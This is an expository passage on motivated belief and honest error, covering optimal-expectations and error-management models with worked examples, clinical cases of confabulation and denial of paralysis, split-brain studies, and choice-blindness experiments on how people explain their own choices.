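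In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, a person forms optimistic beliefs automatically and unconsciously, and she can't tell that they are biased. However, she can't believe in something impossible. She can overrate the chance that her lottery ticket will win, but she can't expect to win without a ticket.

In this model, a little optimism is usually beneficial. A slightly wrong decision is almost as good as the best one, just as a small step from the top of a rounded hill loses hardly any height, while even slight optimism adds the pleasure of hoping. As optimism increases, decisions get worse and the losses eventually offset the added pleasure. If looking forward gave no pleasure, the basic model would give no reason for optimism, and accurate beliefs would be best.

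In one of their examples, Brunnermeier and Parker imagine a market of identical people who can bet for or against a share that has a 75 per cent chance of doing well. Everyone starts with the same evidence and the same money to lose. At the price where the market settles, nobody believes the true figure: 78 per cent of them put the chance at 82 per cent and bet on the share, while the other 22 per cent put it at 38 per cent and bet against it.

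### A worked illustration

A much simpler sum, with invented numbers, illustrates how the two kinds of stakes pull against each other. A novelist has sent her manuscript to a publisher and is waiting for an answer. The evidence supports a probability *p* that the publisher will accept it, and she believes that the probability is *b*. *S* is her outcome stakes, or how much acceptance would mean to her. *A* is her accuracy stakes, which are high if, for example, she has to decide this month whether to give up her job. Her payoff from believing *b* is

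*kS*(*b* − *p*) − (*c*/2)*A*(*b* − *p*)²

The first part is the pleasure of extra hope, and *k* measures how much she enjoys it. This part represents her belief stakes, which grow with *S* because a bigger prize is more pleasant to look forward to. The second part is the loss from planning badly, and *c* measures how severe it is. Because her error is squared, doubling it quadruples the loss.

Her payoff is highest when a little more hope would add as much cost as pleasure. That happens when *kS* = *cA*(*b* − *p*), so the best distortion, *b* − *p*, is *kS*/(*cA*).

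Suppose that *p* is 0.3, *k* is 0.1, *c* is 0.5, and both stakes are 1. The best distortion is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so she does best to believe that her chance is 0.5. The first step away from the evidence benefits her, since moving from 0.30 to 0.31 adds 0.001 of pleasure and only 0.000025 of loss. If she believed her chance was 0.7, the loss would cancel all the pleasure.

| Change | *S* | *A* | Best belief *b* |
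|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both stakes multiplied by 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy stakes doubled | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Outcome stakes tripled | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |

Multiplying both stakes by a thousand leaves her just as wrong as before, because only their ratio matters. Raising the accuracy stakes alone moves her belief closer to the evidence, and raising the outcome stakes alone moves it further away. In this example, the modest thesis that caring makes people more truthful therefore holds for caring about accuracy but fails for caring about the outcome.

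The result for both stakes together assumes that pleasure grows in proportion to *S*, but a prize a thousand times bigger may not be a thousand times more pleasant to think about. If pleasure grew only with the square root of *S*, multiplying both stakes by 1,000 would lower her belief to about 0.306, almost exactly what the evidence supports. Which assumption is closer to real people is an empirical question.

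### Costly errors and cheap ones

The novelist's error is pleasant, but other models deal with errors that keep people safe, even if they are unpleasant. Suppose a woman thinks she can smell gas in her kitchen. If she calls an engineer and there is no leak, that is a false alarm, with loss *F*. If she ignores a real leak, that is a miss, with loss *M*. Let *p* be the probability of a leak.

- Calling the engineer has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, because the call is a mistake only if there is no leak.
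- Ignoring the smell has an expected cost of *pM*.
- She should call when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as saying that *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a wasted call costs 10 and a missed leak costs 990, the threshold is 10/1,000, or 0.01. Suppose she smells something on a hundred evenings, with a 2 per cent chance of a leak each time. If she always calls, she can expect 98 wasted calls, at a total cost of 980. If she never calls, she can expect to miss two leaks, at a total cost of 1,980. Always calling is therefore better, even though she will be mistaken far more often. Again, only the ratio of the costs matters, so multiplying both by 1,000 would leave the threshold at 0.01.

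Friedrich (1993), in *Primary error detection and minimization (PEDMIN) strategies in social cognition*, started from the premise that human thinking is adapted to avoiding especially harmful errors rather than to detecting truth, and applied it to how people test their opinions. Psychologists had found that people tend to look where they expect their opinion to hold, and called this a confirmation bias. For example, an employer who believes that graduates of a certain college make good staff may check how the ones she hired have done without asking what became of the applicants she rejected. This is a poor test of her belief, but it will show her whether she is hiring bad workers, which is the mistake that would hurt her most.

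Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, proposed that humans evolved leanings of this kind. If one sort of error did more harm than the other over many generations, natural selection should have favoured people who leaned towards the less harmful one. They argued that men overestimate women's sexual interest because male ancestors left fewer descendants by missing an opportunity than by being rejected.

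Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, extended the theory to many other biases and worked out the mathematics. In one of their examples, an animal sees something long and thin in the grass, where sticks are nine times as common as snakes. The animal loses 1 unit by moving away from a stick and can lose 50 by letting a snake get close. It should then move away even if what it sees is more than five times as typical of sticks as of snakes. After allowing for the rarity of snakes, it should move away whenever the probability of a snake is above about 2 per cent, which is again *F*/(*F* + *M*).

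Higher stakes can also make the same judgment both more discerning and more biased. Haselton and Nettle expect people to tell cases apart well when useful clues are available and doing so matters a great deal, and to be biased when one error is more harmful than the other. In Haselton and Buss's studies, men and women agreed closely about which courtship signals showed more interest, with correlations above 0.90, but the men still overestimated that interest. Haselton and Nettle conclude that the human mind is well designed, but for "fitness maximization, not truth preservation".

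### Cautious action without false belief

This conclusion does not follow from the gas example, because the woman may call the engineer while correctly thinking that there is almost certainly no leak. Haselton and Nettle do not separate her action from her belief, because they define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning "as if the corresponding proposition were true". Their definition implies that everyone who buys fire insurance believes that their house will burn down.

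McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, make this objection using the film star George Clooney as an example. They suppose that missing a romance would be so much worse for him than a slap in the face that he will approach any woman he thinks has at least a 1 per cent chance of being interested. He knows that 2 per cent of women are interested, so he approaches every woman he meets and gets slapped 98 per cent of the time. He behaves as if he greatly overestimated his chances, but his beliefs are accurate.

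The rabbit that bolts at every rustle may be in the same position. If it treats each rustle as a small risk of a fox, it is right about the risk, and its false alarms don't show that it is mistaken. This somewhat helps the enactive view, because a concern for staying alive could then cause needless flight without false beliefs.

McKay and Efferson do not rule out useful false beliefs, but they think the theory needs an extra assumption to explain them. People expect an approaching sound to arrive sooner than it does, and Haselton and Nettle think this error protects them. McKay and Efferson answer that people would do better still to know the exact arrival time and step aside early. Misjudging the time helps only if something prevents the brain from judging it accurately, perhaps because the necessary circuits would require too many resources. If some error is unavoidable, it is better to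 expect the object too soon than too late. McKay and Efferson leave others to find out whether such a limit exists.

The objection gives more reason to expect accurate beliefs than truthful speech, because speaking is also an action. A woman who puts the chance of a gas leak at 2 per cent might shout "There's a gas leak!" because she cares about her family and wants them out of the house. Her belief is accurate, but what she says is neither sincere nor well calibrated.

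### What the models predict for experiments

All these results follow from assumptions about what people enjoy and how much their errors harm them. The values of *k* and *c* in the novelist's case are made up, and nobody can measure such values in a real person. Caplan admits that his examples from history and daily life can't prove him right. None of the models shows how people actually behave, but they make different predictions for experimenters to test.

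If Caplan is right, people should become less biased when they bear the consequences of their mistakes, by an amount that depends on how strongly they are attached to the belief. Caplan (2000) used this prediction in *Rational Irrationality* to clarify a dispute about economics experiments, in which critics said that participants behave irrationally only because they have too little to lose. He argued that even a small taste for irrationality could account for many of the odd results. Someone with such a small taste would seem perfectly rational whenever mistakes cost money, but could still be very irrational about politics. If the critics who attribute bias to ignorance are right, however, a reward for accuracy should make little difference to people who cannot look up the answer.

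Brunnermeier and Parker's model also implies that rewards for accuracy reduce bias, while a bigger prize for one particular answer increases it. An experimenter who raises both rewards together may see no change and wrongly conclude that stakes have no effect. In this model, all the benefit of optimism comes from looking forward, so people should also be less optimistic when they will learn the answer at once. Caplan's model does not limit the benefit to looking forward, because a person can enjoy a false belief about the distant past.

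Error management and optimal expectations can have opposite implications. The more the woman waiting to hear about her lump has to lose, the more she would enjoy believing that it is harmless, which may be why some people avoid medical tests. But the more she would lose by ignoring a cancer, the readier she should be to act as if she had one. Both could be true of her under McKay and Efferson's distinction, since she could go to the clinic that afternoon and still tell herself that the lump is harmless.

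Experimenters therefore can't reliably infer people's beliefs from how cautious they are. According to McKay and Efferson, someone may take more care because she thinks danger is more likely, because she thinks missing it would be worse, or because she has become more confident that missing it is the worse error. Paying the same for every correct answer makes the errors equally costly, but that may not be enough. In a 2009 experiment by Wilke and Barrett, participants guessed whether each step of a computerised search would turn up something such as fruit, and earned the same for every correct guess. They guessed as if successes came in streaks, though the sequence was as random as coin tosses.

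McKay and Efferson point out that every way of guessing such a sequence earns the same on average, so participants could have guessed in streaks without believing in them. They suggest using two coins in turn, one weighted towards heads and the other towards tails, so that the results tend to alternate. A participant who kept betting on streaks would then lose money, which would be much better evidence that she expected them.

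## Case reports of patients who confabulate

The classic cause of confabulation is Korsakoff's syndrome, in which a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking, damages memory far more than other mental abilities. Doctors also see confabulation after head injuries, brain infections and burst arteries near the frontal lobes. A related condition, anosognosia, leaves patients unaware of a disability, so a woman whose left arm is paralysed may insist she can lift it.

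### A man who thought it was 1976

*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes a 61-year-old man, C, whom a neighbour found collapsed on the pavement. C admitted to drinking a bottle of whisky a day. It was August in the early 2000s, but he told doctors at a London hospital that it was December 1976 and that he was 42. Staff could check much of what he told them.

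| What C said | The facts |
|---|---|
| He had been in hospital for two days | He had been there for about ten weeks |
| He was near the coast of Essex | He was in central London |
| He had not seen his brother for a long time, because his brother had emigrated | His brother visited him every week |
| He had recently married a local girl in Lancaster | He had married long ago and had been separated for years |
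| He had worked as an aircraft technician the year before | He had done that job 30 years earlier |

C also took a test devised by the neuropsychologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba, which covers personal facts, past events, time and place, and general knowledge. It includes questions that most people can answer only with "I don't know". C answered some of these too, saying for example that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur. He confabulated most about events in his own life. His IQ was 90, not far below the 101 that Kopelman estimated it had been before the illness.

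Many of C's stories came from his real past, but a belief that he was living in 1976 would not explain all his errors. He named Richard Nixon as the American president and Margaret Thatcher as the British prime minister, though neither was in office that year. Not all his errors flattered or comforted him, either. He said that he had "worked with chickens, sorting them out, weighing them", and that his brother, who visited him every week, was abroad.

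The evidence that C was sincere is mostly what he said, and patients who act on their confabulations give better evidence. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist, in hospital after an artery burst in her brain, who kept walking out of therapy sessions because she was convinced she had patients to see. It also describes a young lawyer with an inflamed brain who searched desperately for her files because she thought a court was expecting her. Her desperation strongly suggests that she cared about missing the hearing.

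### Failed checking

The psychologist Morris Moscovitch called confabulation "honest lying". His explanation separates finding a memory from checking it.

1. A question such as "What did you do yesterday?" starts a search.
2. Something comes to mind, often by loose association. It may be a real event from the wrong decade, or a mixture of several.
3. Normally, processes that depend on the frontal lobes test this candidate against what else the person knows, and she rejects it if it does not fit.
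4. If damage has disrupted those processes, she accepts the candidate and reports it as a memory.

The philosopher William Hirstein extended this idea beyond memory in *Brain Fiction* (2005). He argued that confabulation needs two faults, one that produces a false memory or perception and another that stops the person from rejecting it. Someone with only a memory fault would say she couldn't remember. By his definition, a person confabulates when she confidently claims and believes something badly grounded, and doesn't know that it is badly grounded but should.

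*Confabulation what is associated with its rise and fall*, by Bajo, Fleminger and colleagues, gives some support to the idea of two faults. Over nine months, the severity of patients' confabulation rose and fell with their memory problems and with their errors on tests of planning and judgment, such as estimating how fast a horse can gallop. But Schnider's confabulating patients did no worse on such tests than equally forgetful patients who did not confabulate, so a general weakness in checking cannot be the whole explanation.

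### Confusing the past with the present

Schnider thinks his patients have lost something much more specific, the ability to sense whether a memory applies to the present. He tests this ability with pictures.

1. The patient watches a long series of pictures and says when one has already appeared. She can rely on familiarity, because only repeated pictures look familiar.
2. Later she sees the same pictures in a different order, and again has to identify only those that repeat *within this series*. Every picture now looks familiar, so she has to sense whether she saw it in this series or only in the earlier one.

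Healthy people find the second series of pictures easy. Forgetful patients who do not confabulate do about as well on it as on the first. Patients who act on their confabulations make many more false alarms, claiming to have just seen pictures that they saw only in the first series. When individual patients regained the ability to tell the two series apart, they also stopped confabulating.

In healthy people, recordings of brain activity show a distinct response to these old but not yet repeated pictures after 200 to 300 milliseconds, before the person recognises what the picture is. If Schnider is right, the psychiatrist's thought of her patients already felt current when it came to her, so she did not reach her mistaken belief by considering whether she still had any.

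Schnider connects this ability with extinction, the process by which an animal stops expecting a reward that no longer comes. The psychiatrist went on expecting her patients even though she never found them waiting. In another test, patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. The confabulators learned the pattern as well as other forgetful patients did, but they were slower to change their choice when the target moved to the other face.

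Schnider's explanation covers only some confabulation. A fairly small proportion of patients who merely say false things in conversation have the deficit he describes. Most people with damage in the relevant area never develop lasting confusion about reality, and he does not know why.

### Whether confabulations are wishful

If patients invent what they would like to be true, their concerns may help cause their errors. *Is the content of confabulation positive?* (Fotopoulou, Conway and colleagues, 2008) compared false memories from 10 confabulating patients, 10 healthy people and four patients with memory loss who did not confabulate.

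Fotopoulou's 2005 doctoral thesis, *Confabulation*, describes the method in a version with three such memory patients. She let the patients talk freely for 45 to 90 minutes, and consulted relatives, staff and medical files to identify each patient's first 20 false statements. One man said he had been player of the year at school three years running, but his mother remembered him winning once. The other participants recalled 20 true memories and then deliberately altered them. Two students who did not know the hypothesis rated on a seven-point scale how much better or worse each false statement made the speaker's situation look than the truth did.

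In the published study, the confabulating patients' false memories were significantly more pleasant and self-enhancing than those of the other groups. The more depressed the patients were, the more positive their confabulations.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the other participants knew they were making things up, and may have had no wish to flatter themselves. Second, the truth about someone in hospital with brain damage is usually bleak, so even a random error is likely to be more pleasant than the truth. C's old job and marriage were better than his present circumstances, but he could have confused past with present without any wish to return to them.

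Another experiment in Fotopoulou's thesis partly answers the second point. Patients retold emotional stories, some written about themselves and some about other people. Their errors were self-serving, and neither poor memory nor poor planning explained this. Because the patients were distorting a story they had just heard, their bleak circumstances could not make every error look like an improvement.

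But other researchers did not find that confabulations were reliably pleasant. In *Confabulations are emotionally charged, but not always for the best* (2010), two judges rated statements from 24 patients with memory disorders. The patients' confabulations were more emotional than their true memories, but the extra emotion could be pleasant or unpleasant. Mood also had a different effect, with some sign that patients' memories, true and false, matched how they felt. The other study compared confabulations with the truths they replaced or with other people's inventions, while the 2010 study compared them with the same patients' real memories. That difference could explain why the studies disagree about pleasantness, but it explains less well why they disagree about mood.

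To test whether pleasantness affects the filter itself, Liverani, Manuel and colleagues in Schnider's laboratory gave 19 healthy people the two-series task with pleasant and neutral pictures (*No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, 2016). The brain response that marks filtering was equally strong for both kinds. In the second series, participants correctly identified about 96 per cent of pleasant pictures and 97 per cent of neutral ones as not yet repeated. But a pleasant photograph is a poor substitute for something a person badly wants to be true, and a study of 19 people could miss a small effect. Liverani and colleagues also cite patients who repeatedly felt an urge to organise funerals for living relatives, which is hard to explain as wishful thinking.

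Fotopoulou concluded that both brain damage and motive contribute to confabulation, with the damage releasing emotional memories that the brain would normally hold back. Liverani and colleagues accept that motives may influence what patients confabulate about, but this influence would not explain why they confabulate in the first place. The view that damage causes confabulation and motive influences its content best fits the evidence so far from Schnider's patients. The evidence leaves open a larger role for motive in patients who confabulate only in conversation, some of whom may be covering the embarrassment of having no answer.

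### Denial of paralysis

Motive has a longer history as an explanation of anosognosia. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski noticed that some patients who ignored their paralysis had dreaded it for years, according to *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*. In the 1950s, Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued that such patients were protecting themselves from distress. Their evidence, according to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, came from relatives and close associates, who reported that even before falling ill, these patients had coped with trouble by denial more often than other patients had. Seeing the patients deny their paralysis may have influenced how these people remembered their earlier character.

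*The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* notes that patients with anosognosia often admit to pain or poor sight while denying that they are paralysed. If a general wish to be well caused the denial, they should deny those problems too. The side of the brain damage also seems to matter. Patients with damage on the left are often depressed about their condition, while those with damage on the right tend to play it down or joke about it, though both groups have a great deal to lose. Some patients may receive no signal that an arm has failed to move, or may feel it moving when it is still.

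However, patients' answers can change from one moment to the next, and some behave as if they partly know about their paralysis. Their sincerity is therefore less certain than that of the psychiatrist who walked out to see her patients.

### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

In most clinical cases, nobody knows exactly what caused a patient's false statement. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying patients whose surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, to treat epilepsy. A picture flashed to the left of where such a patient is looking reaches the right half, which controls the left hand but usually cannot speak. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* reports that these patients typically say they saw nothing but point to a related picture with their left hand.

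In the late 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left half of a boy's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. From a set of pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". The researchers knew the snow had prompted him to choose the shovel, because they had shown him the snowy scene. Gazzaniga proposed that the left half contains an "interpreter", a system that produces explanations for behaviour from whatever information it has.

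Researchers have since questioned how divided split-brain patients are. In 2017 Yair Pinto and others reported two patients who could indicate, in words or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in view. In *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), Pinto, Villa and colleagues argue that the operation splits automatic processes but leaves conscious ones unified. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* says that the newer studies still confirm a split in visual perception.

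If more information crosses between the halves of the brain than Gazzaniga supposed, the boy may have had some hint of the snow. His explanation would still have been wrong, but it would be less clear that he lacked the information to give the right one. He may also have been making a sensible guess. Nothing was at stake for him in explaining the shovel, so his case shows how easily an explanation can be ungrounded but is little evidence about whether high stakes would prevent this.

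### Caring without a working check

In her thesis, Fotopoulou describes a patient she calls David, who went to his mother's house because he was worried that he had not heard from her. The strangers who opened the door told him, as they had before, that they had bought the house 15 years earlier and that his parents were dead. He did not believe them and left. David's concern for his mother led him to check on her, as defenders of the caring claim would expect, but it did not correct his false belief.

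He is a clear counterexample to the idea that caring is enough for truthfulness, because he acted on his concern but could not use the answer to correct himself. The recovery of Schnider's patients suggests the same, because their beliefs improved along with their performance on a picture task unrelated to how much they cared.

Indifference cannot explain every case. *Confabulation* reports that patients with damage on both sides of the brain were often indifferent and unmotivated, which gives some support to a defender who could say that brain damage weakens caring as well. But the three patients with damage only on the right were anxious and preoccupied with their treatment, and they confabulated with more conviction.

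The defender might also argue that checking may itself be a form of caring, because the filter shares much of its brain circuitry with the system that processes rewards. Schnider's evidence on this is mixed. The brain region responsible for the filter responds when an expected event fails to happen, even if the event is neutral and brings no reward, so the filter, once it exists, seems to work even when nothing is at stake in the particular case. But it belongs to a living person with many concerns, so we cannot learn from these patients whether a similar check could make a being with no concerns truthful.

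### What damaged brains and small samples can show

Someone who thinks that caring is sufficient for truthfulness can still object that damaged brains are weak evidence about healthy ones, and claim only that caring is sufficient in a working brain. The case reports don't refute this narrower claim, but anyone who makes it concedes that a person also needs a mechanism for checking, which caring does not supply.

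Patients and healthy people are not sharply divided. Healthy people also invent reasons for what they do, and a temporary chemical change can weaken the filter in an undamaged brain. Schnider's group gave healthy volunteers L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, and tested them on a very difficult version of the picture task. The volunteers made more false alarms than when they took a drug that blocks dopamine, but they only misjudged pictures and did not act on false beliefs as some patients do.

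A counterexample counts only if someone has checked the facts and the patient is sincere. Even then, it cannot show how common such errors are, because doctors are more likely to write up a patient who tells strange stories than one who gets the date wrong. Averages from small groups are also unstable. With 10 patients, a correlation between mood and pleasantness has to be above about 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match, to reach the usual level of statistical significance. With 24 patients, it has to be above about 0.40. Small studies can therefore detect only strong relationships, and the relationships they report are likely to look stronger than they are. The conflicting results on mood may be due as much to small samples as to real differences between the patients.

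## Experiments in which people explain their own choices

Gazzaniga and LeDoux could check the split-brain boy's explanation because they knew the real cause of his choice. Other psychologists have used the same method with healthy people, whose errors can't be blamed on brain damage. They influence a person's choice, ask the person to explain it, and compare the explanation with the known influence. But recent experiments suggest that many participants notice more than they say. If so, they know their own minds better than psychologists thought and may be less candid about them.

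### Stockings, a novel and a cold teacher

Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *Telling More Than We Can Know*) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers like to look at everything before deciding. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer suggested that it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

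Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people cannot observe the mental processes behind their choices. Instead, people ask themselves what would plausibly lead someone to choose as they did, and report that. They are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

The best support for this idea comes from another of their studies, in which students read part of John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* where a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the story, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have much the same effect. The readers' explanations could therefore have come from a general idea of what makes writing moving, which anyone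 could have applied without reading the story.

In a third study, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw a version in which he was warm, and half saw one in which he was cold and rigid. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them like him less. But his accent was the same in both versions, so their dislike of him had made it irritating.

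Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose tasks in which participants had little reason to protect their self-esteem. Their results therefore support the view that people can give ungrounded explanations without any wish to believe them. In a later review, *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn likewise conclude that people fail to know themselves more often because much of the mind is inaccessible than because they repress unwelcome thoughts. But these studies are weak evidence about people who care a great deal, since few people care much about choices such as which pair of stockings is best.

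Nisbett and Wilson also admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the researchers had been no better at predicting what would influence people than the participants were at reporting it. They discovered the effect of position by accident, while trying to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes.

### What the participants could have known

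Critics objected that the participants had no way of knowing what had caused their choices. The effect of position appears only when someone compares the choices of many people. Each shopper saw one row of stockings once, and she would have had to choose again with the pairs in a different order to find out whether position had influenced her.

The same problem affects an experiment in which 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and then answered questions such as "name a detergent", for which the expected answer was Tide. Across eight sets of words, memorising a related pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs when they explained their answers, and a typical explanation was "My mother uses Tide". But if 10 per cent would have given the expected answer anyway, about half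 of those who gave it after memorising a related pair would have done so without the pair. The student who mentioned his mother may therefore have been right, but neither he nor the researchers could tell.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings study misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper might know that the right-hand pair looked best to her. She can't observe why it looked best, but that may be no more a failure of introspection than being unable to feel her liver working.

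Even if the shoppers could not have known the cause of their preference, they should not have answered as if they did. Someone who cannot know why she preferred one pair should say so, or at least sound doubtful. The shoppers who confidently denied that position had affected their choice were badly calibrated.

### The card trick

Nisbett and Wilson could show that people in general were wrong about the causes of their choices, but usually not that a particular person was. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that nobody was continuing this line of research, even though the 1977 article was famous. They had already developed a method that could catch individuals out. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a conjuring trick:

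1. The experimenter holds up photographs of two women and asks which is more attractive. Behind each photograph he has hidden a copy of the other one.
2. The participant points to a face.
3. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides the hidden card across the table, covering the original with his sleeve.
4. The participant picks up the photograph of the woman she rejected and explains why she chose her.

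The study had 120 participants, two of whom the researchers later excluded. Each person saw 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped the faces in three of the pairs. Depending on their group, people had two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to choose. The faces in each pair were fairly similar for half the groups and less similar for the other half.

People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Counting what they said afterwards, they noticed at most 26 per cent. They noticed somewhat more when they had unlimited time, but the similarity of the faces made no difference.

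The explanations for swapped faces were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as those for faces people had really chosen. Some explanations mentioned a feature that only the new face had, so that feature could not have been the reason for the original choice. Others fitted only the face originally chosen. For example, some participants praised a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face. These people had kept some memory of their real reason but applied it to the wrong woman.

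Johansson and colleagues checked whether people had noticed the swapped faces and kept quiet. After the experiment they asked increasingly direct questions, then described an imaginary experiment in which someone secretly swaps the faces. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted such a swap. Many were astonished to hear that it had just happened to them. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that these interviews showed the effect was real and that people were not simply afraid to say something odd was going on.

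### Jam, tea and moral opinions

Faces are hard to describe and remember, so researchers next tried the trick with other things. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stand in a Swedish supermarket and used jars with a lid at each end and a different product in each half. A shopper tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The experimenter then turned both jars upside down, so when the shopper was asked to try her choice again and explain why she liked it, she got the product she had rejected.

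About 14 per cent of shoppers noticed the swap at once, for both jam and tea. The total rose to about a third when Hall and colleagues included people who said later that they had noticed, and people who only remarked that the second taste seemed stronger or sweeter. Even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or between mango tea and tea that smelled of aniseed, shoppers noticed fewer than half the swaps. They also rated the two products as easy to tell apart.

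Half the shoppers knew that they would take home the product they chose. This gave them a stake in accuracy, because a mistake would leave them with a jar of something they liked less. Hall and colleagues expected these shoppers to notice the switch more often, but the gift made no difference for jam, and shoppers promised tea detected the switch less often than those who were not (19.6 per cent compared with 46.3 per cent).

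This result is weak evidence against the idea that higher stakes reliably make people more alert, because a jar of jam is a small prize and each tea group had fewer than 50 people. A gift may also make people more reluctant to complain. Hall and colleagues considered this but thought it more likely that shoppers without a gift had claimed to notice swaps they had missed. Either way, the reports are an imperfect measure of what people noticed.

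Moral opinions seem a better test, because people care about them and may be proud of them. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people to rate how much they agreed with statements about moral principles or issues in the news. A hidden layer of paper then reversed the meaning of some statements, so that a person who had agreed that something was wrong appeared to have agreed that it was permissible. When asked to read out statements and explain their answers, people did not comment on most of the reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

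These people may still have had real moral opinions. A person who sees her own mark beside a statement has good evidence that she agreed with it. She may decide that she misread the question or wasn't paying attention, since in ordinary life either is more likely than the sheet of paper having changed. If she then defends the statement, her explanation is ungrounded, but her mistaken belief about what she wrote is reasonable.

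### Signs that people notice the swaps

All these experiments depend on people speaking up when something seems wrong. James Moore and Patrick Haggard pointed out in 2006 that some people who said nothing might have detected the problem without reporting it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this possibility in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (December 2025) by measuring people's pupils, which widen when something surprises them.

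In Grassi and colleagues' first experiment, 41 people saw 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer and chose the photograph they thought more beautiful in each pair. For eight pairs, the computer then showed the rejected photograph for five seconds and prompted them to explain "your choice". At the end, the researchers revealed the swaps and asked people to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30.

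People reported 56.4 per cent of the swaps at the time. With those they identified afterwards, the total rose to 92.1 per cent. On average they marked between seven and eight pairs afterwards, and nearly seven were correct, whereas marking that many at random would have caught about two. The difference between immediate and later detection was especially large for the first swap, which only 10 people reported at the time but 31 identified later.

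Ten people reported no swaps during the experiment. In an earlier study they would have counted as completely choice blind, but they later identified as many swaps as everyone else. Another 23 reported some swaps but not others they had noticed. Grassi and colleagues therefore estimate that up to 80 per cent of participants concealed at least one swap they had detected.

People could mark the right pairs afterwards without having noticed the swaps at the time. Someone who remembers liking the picture of the lake and explaining the picture of the forest could work out from the sheet that the pictures had been swapped. This is unlikely to be the general explanation, because 30 of the 41 people mentioned the swaps when asked whether they had noticed anything special, before anyone had told them about the swaps. Their pupils also widened more for swapped pictures than for pictures they had chosen,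 even when they said nothing about the swap.

The pupil evidence has limits. For the few swaps that people neither reported nor identified later, the widening was smaller and could have been due to chance, but only 16 of these trials had usable recordings. An earlier study by Philip Pärnamets and others had also found wider pupils after unreported swaps, and they suggested that the brain was working harder without the person being aware of a mismatch. Pupil size alone cannot rule this out, but combined with what people said before they were told about the swaps, it makes covert detection the better explanation for most of the unreported swaps in this experiment.

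Grassi and colleagues then used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, which are much closer to the original materials.

| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 41 | 23 |
| Swaps reported at the time | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Swaps reported at the time or identified afterwards | 92.1% | 71.7% |
| Unreported swaps identified afterwards | 83.3% | 29.4% |

For about a quarter of the face swaps, nothing people said showed that they had noticed. Some of this may be forgetting, since people later failed to identify nearly half of the face swaps they had reported at the time. But the result is still consistent with real choice blindness, particularly for things that are hard to remember.

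It is also unclear how far these results apply to the card trick, because people holding a photograph can't blame a swap on a software error, as people at a computer can. Many of Johansson's participants were astonished, which would be hard to explain if they had only been pretending not to notice. In the computer experiments, many of the participants who said nothing about the swap had probably noticed it. The share who had noticed in the other experiments is unknown.

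### Prizes and choices that matter

Grassi and colleagues also tried to make people care more. They told 21 of the 41 people who judged colour photographs that each correct choice would improve their chances in a draw for four 50-euro vouchers. A choice counted as correct if other people had rated the chosen picture more beautiful. The other 20 heard nothing about a prize for correct choices.

The prize made no detectable difference to how often people reported swaps, but the result is too imprecise to tell us much about whether a prize matters. Grassi and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.088, where 1 means that the two groups had the same odds of reporting a swap. This estimate implies that the prize cut the odds to about an eleventh. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.004 to 1.72, so the data are compatible with a prize that almost stops people from reporting swaps, one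 that has no effect, and one that raises the odds by 72 per cent.

The groups were small, and people without the prize were well motivated, rating their motivation at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 6.2 for the others. The prize also rewarded people for choosing the right picture, not for noticing swaps. People who thought the computer had recorded the wrong choice had a reason to say so, but they had to work out that reason for themselves. The experiment therefore does not support the conclusion that having a stake in accuracy has no effect.

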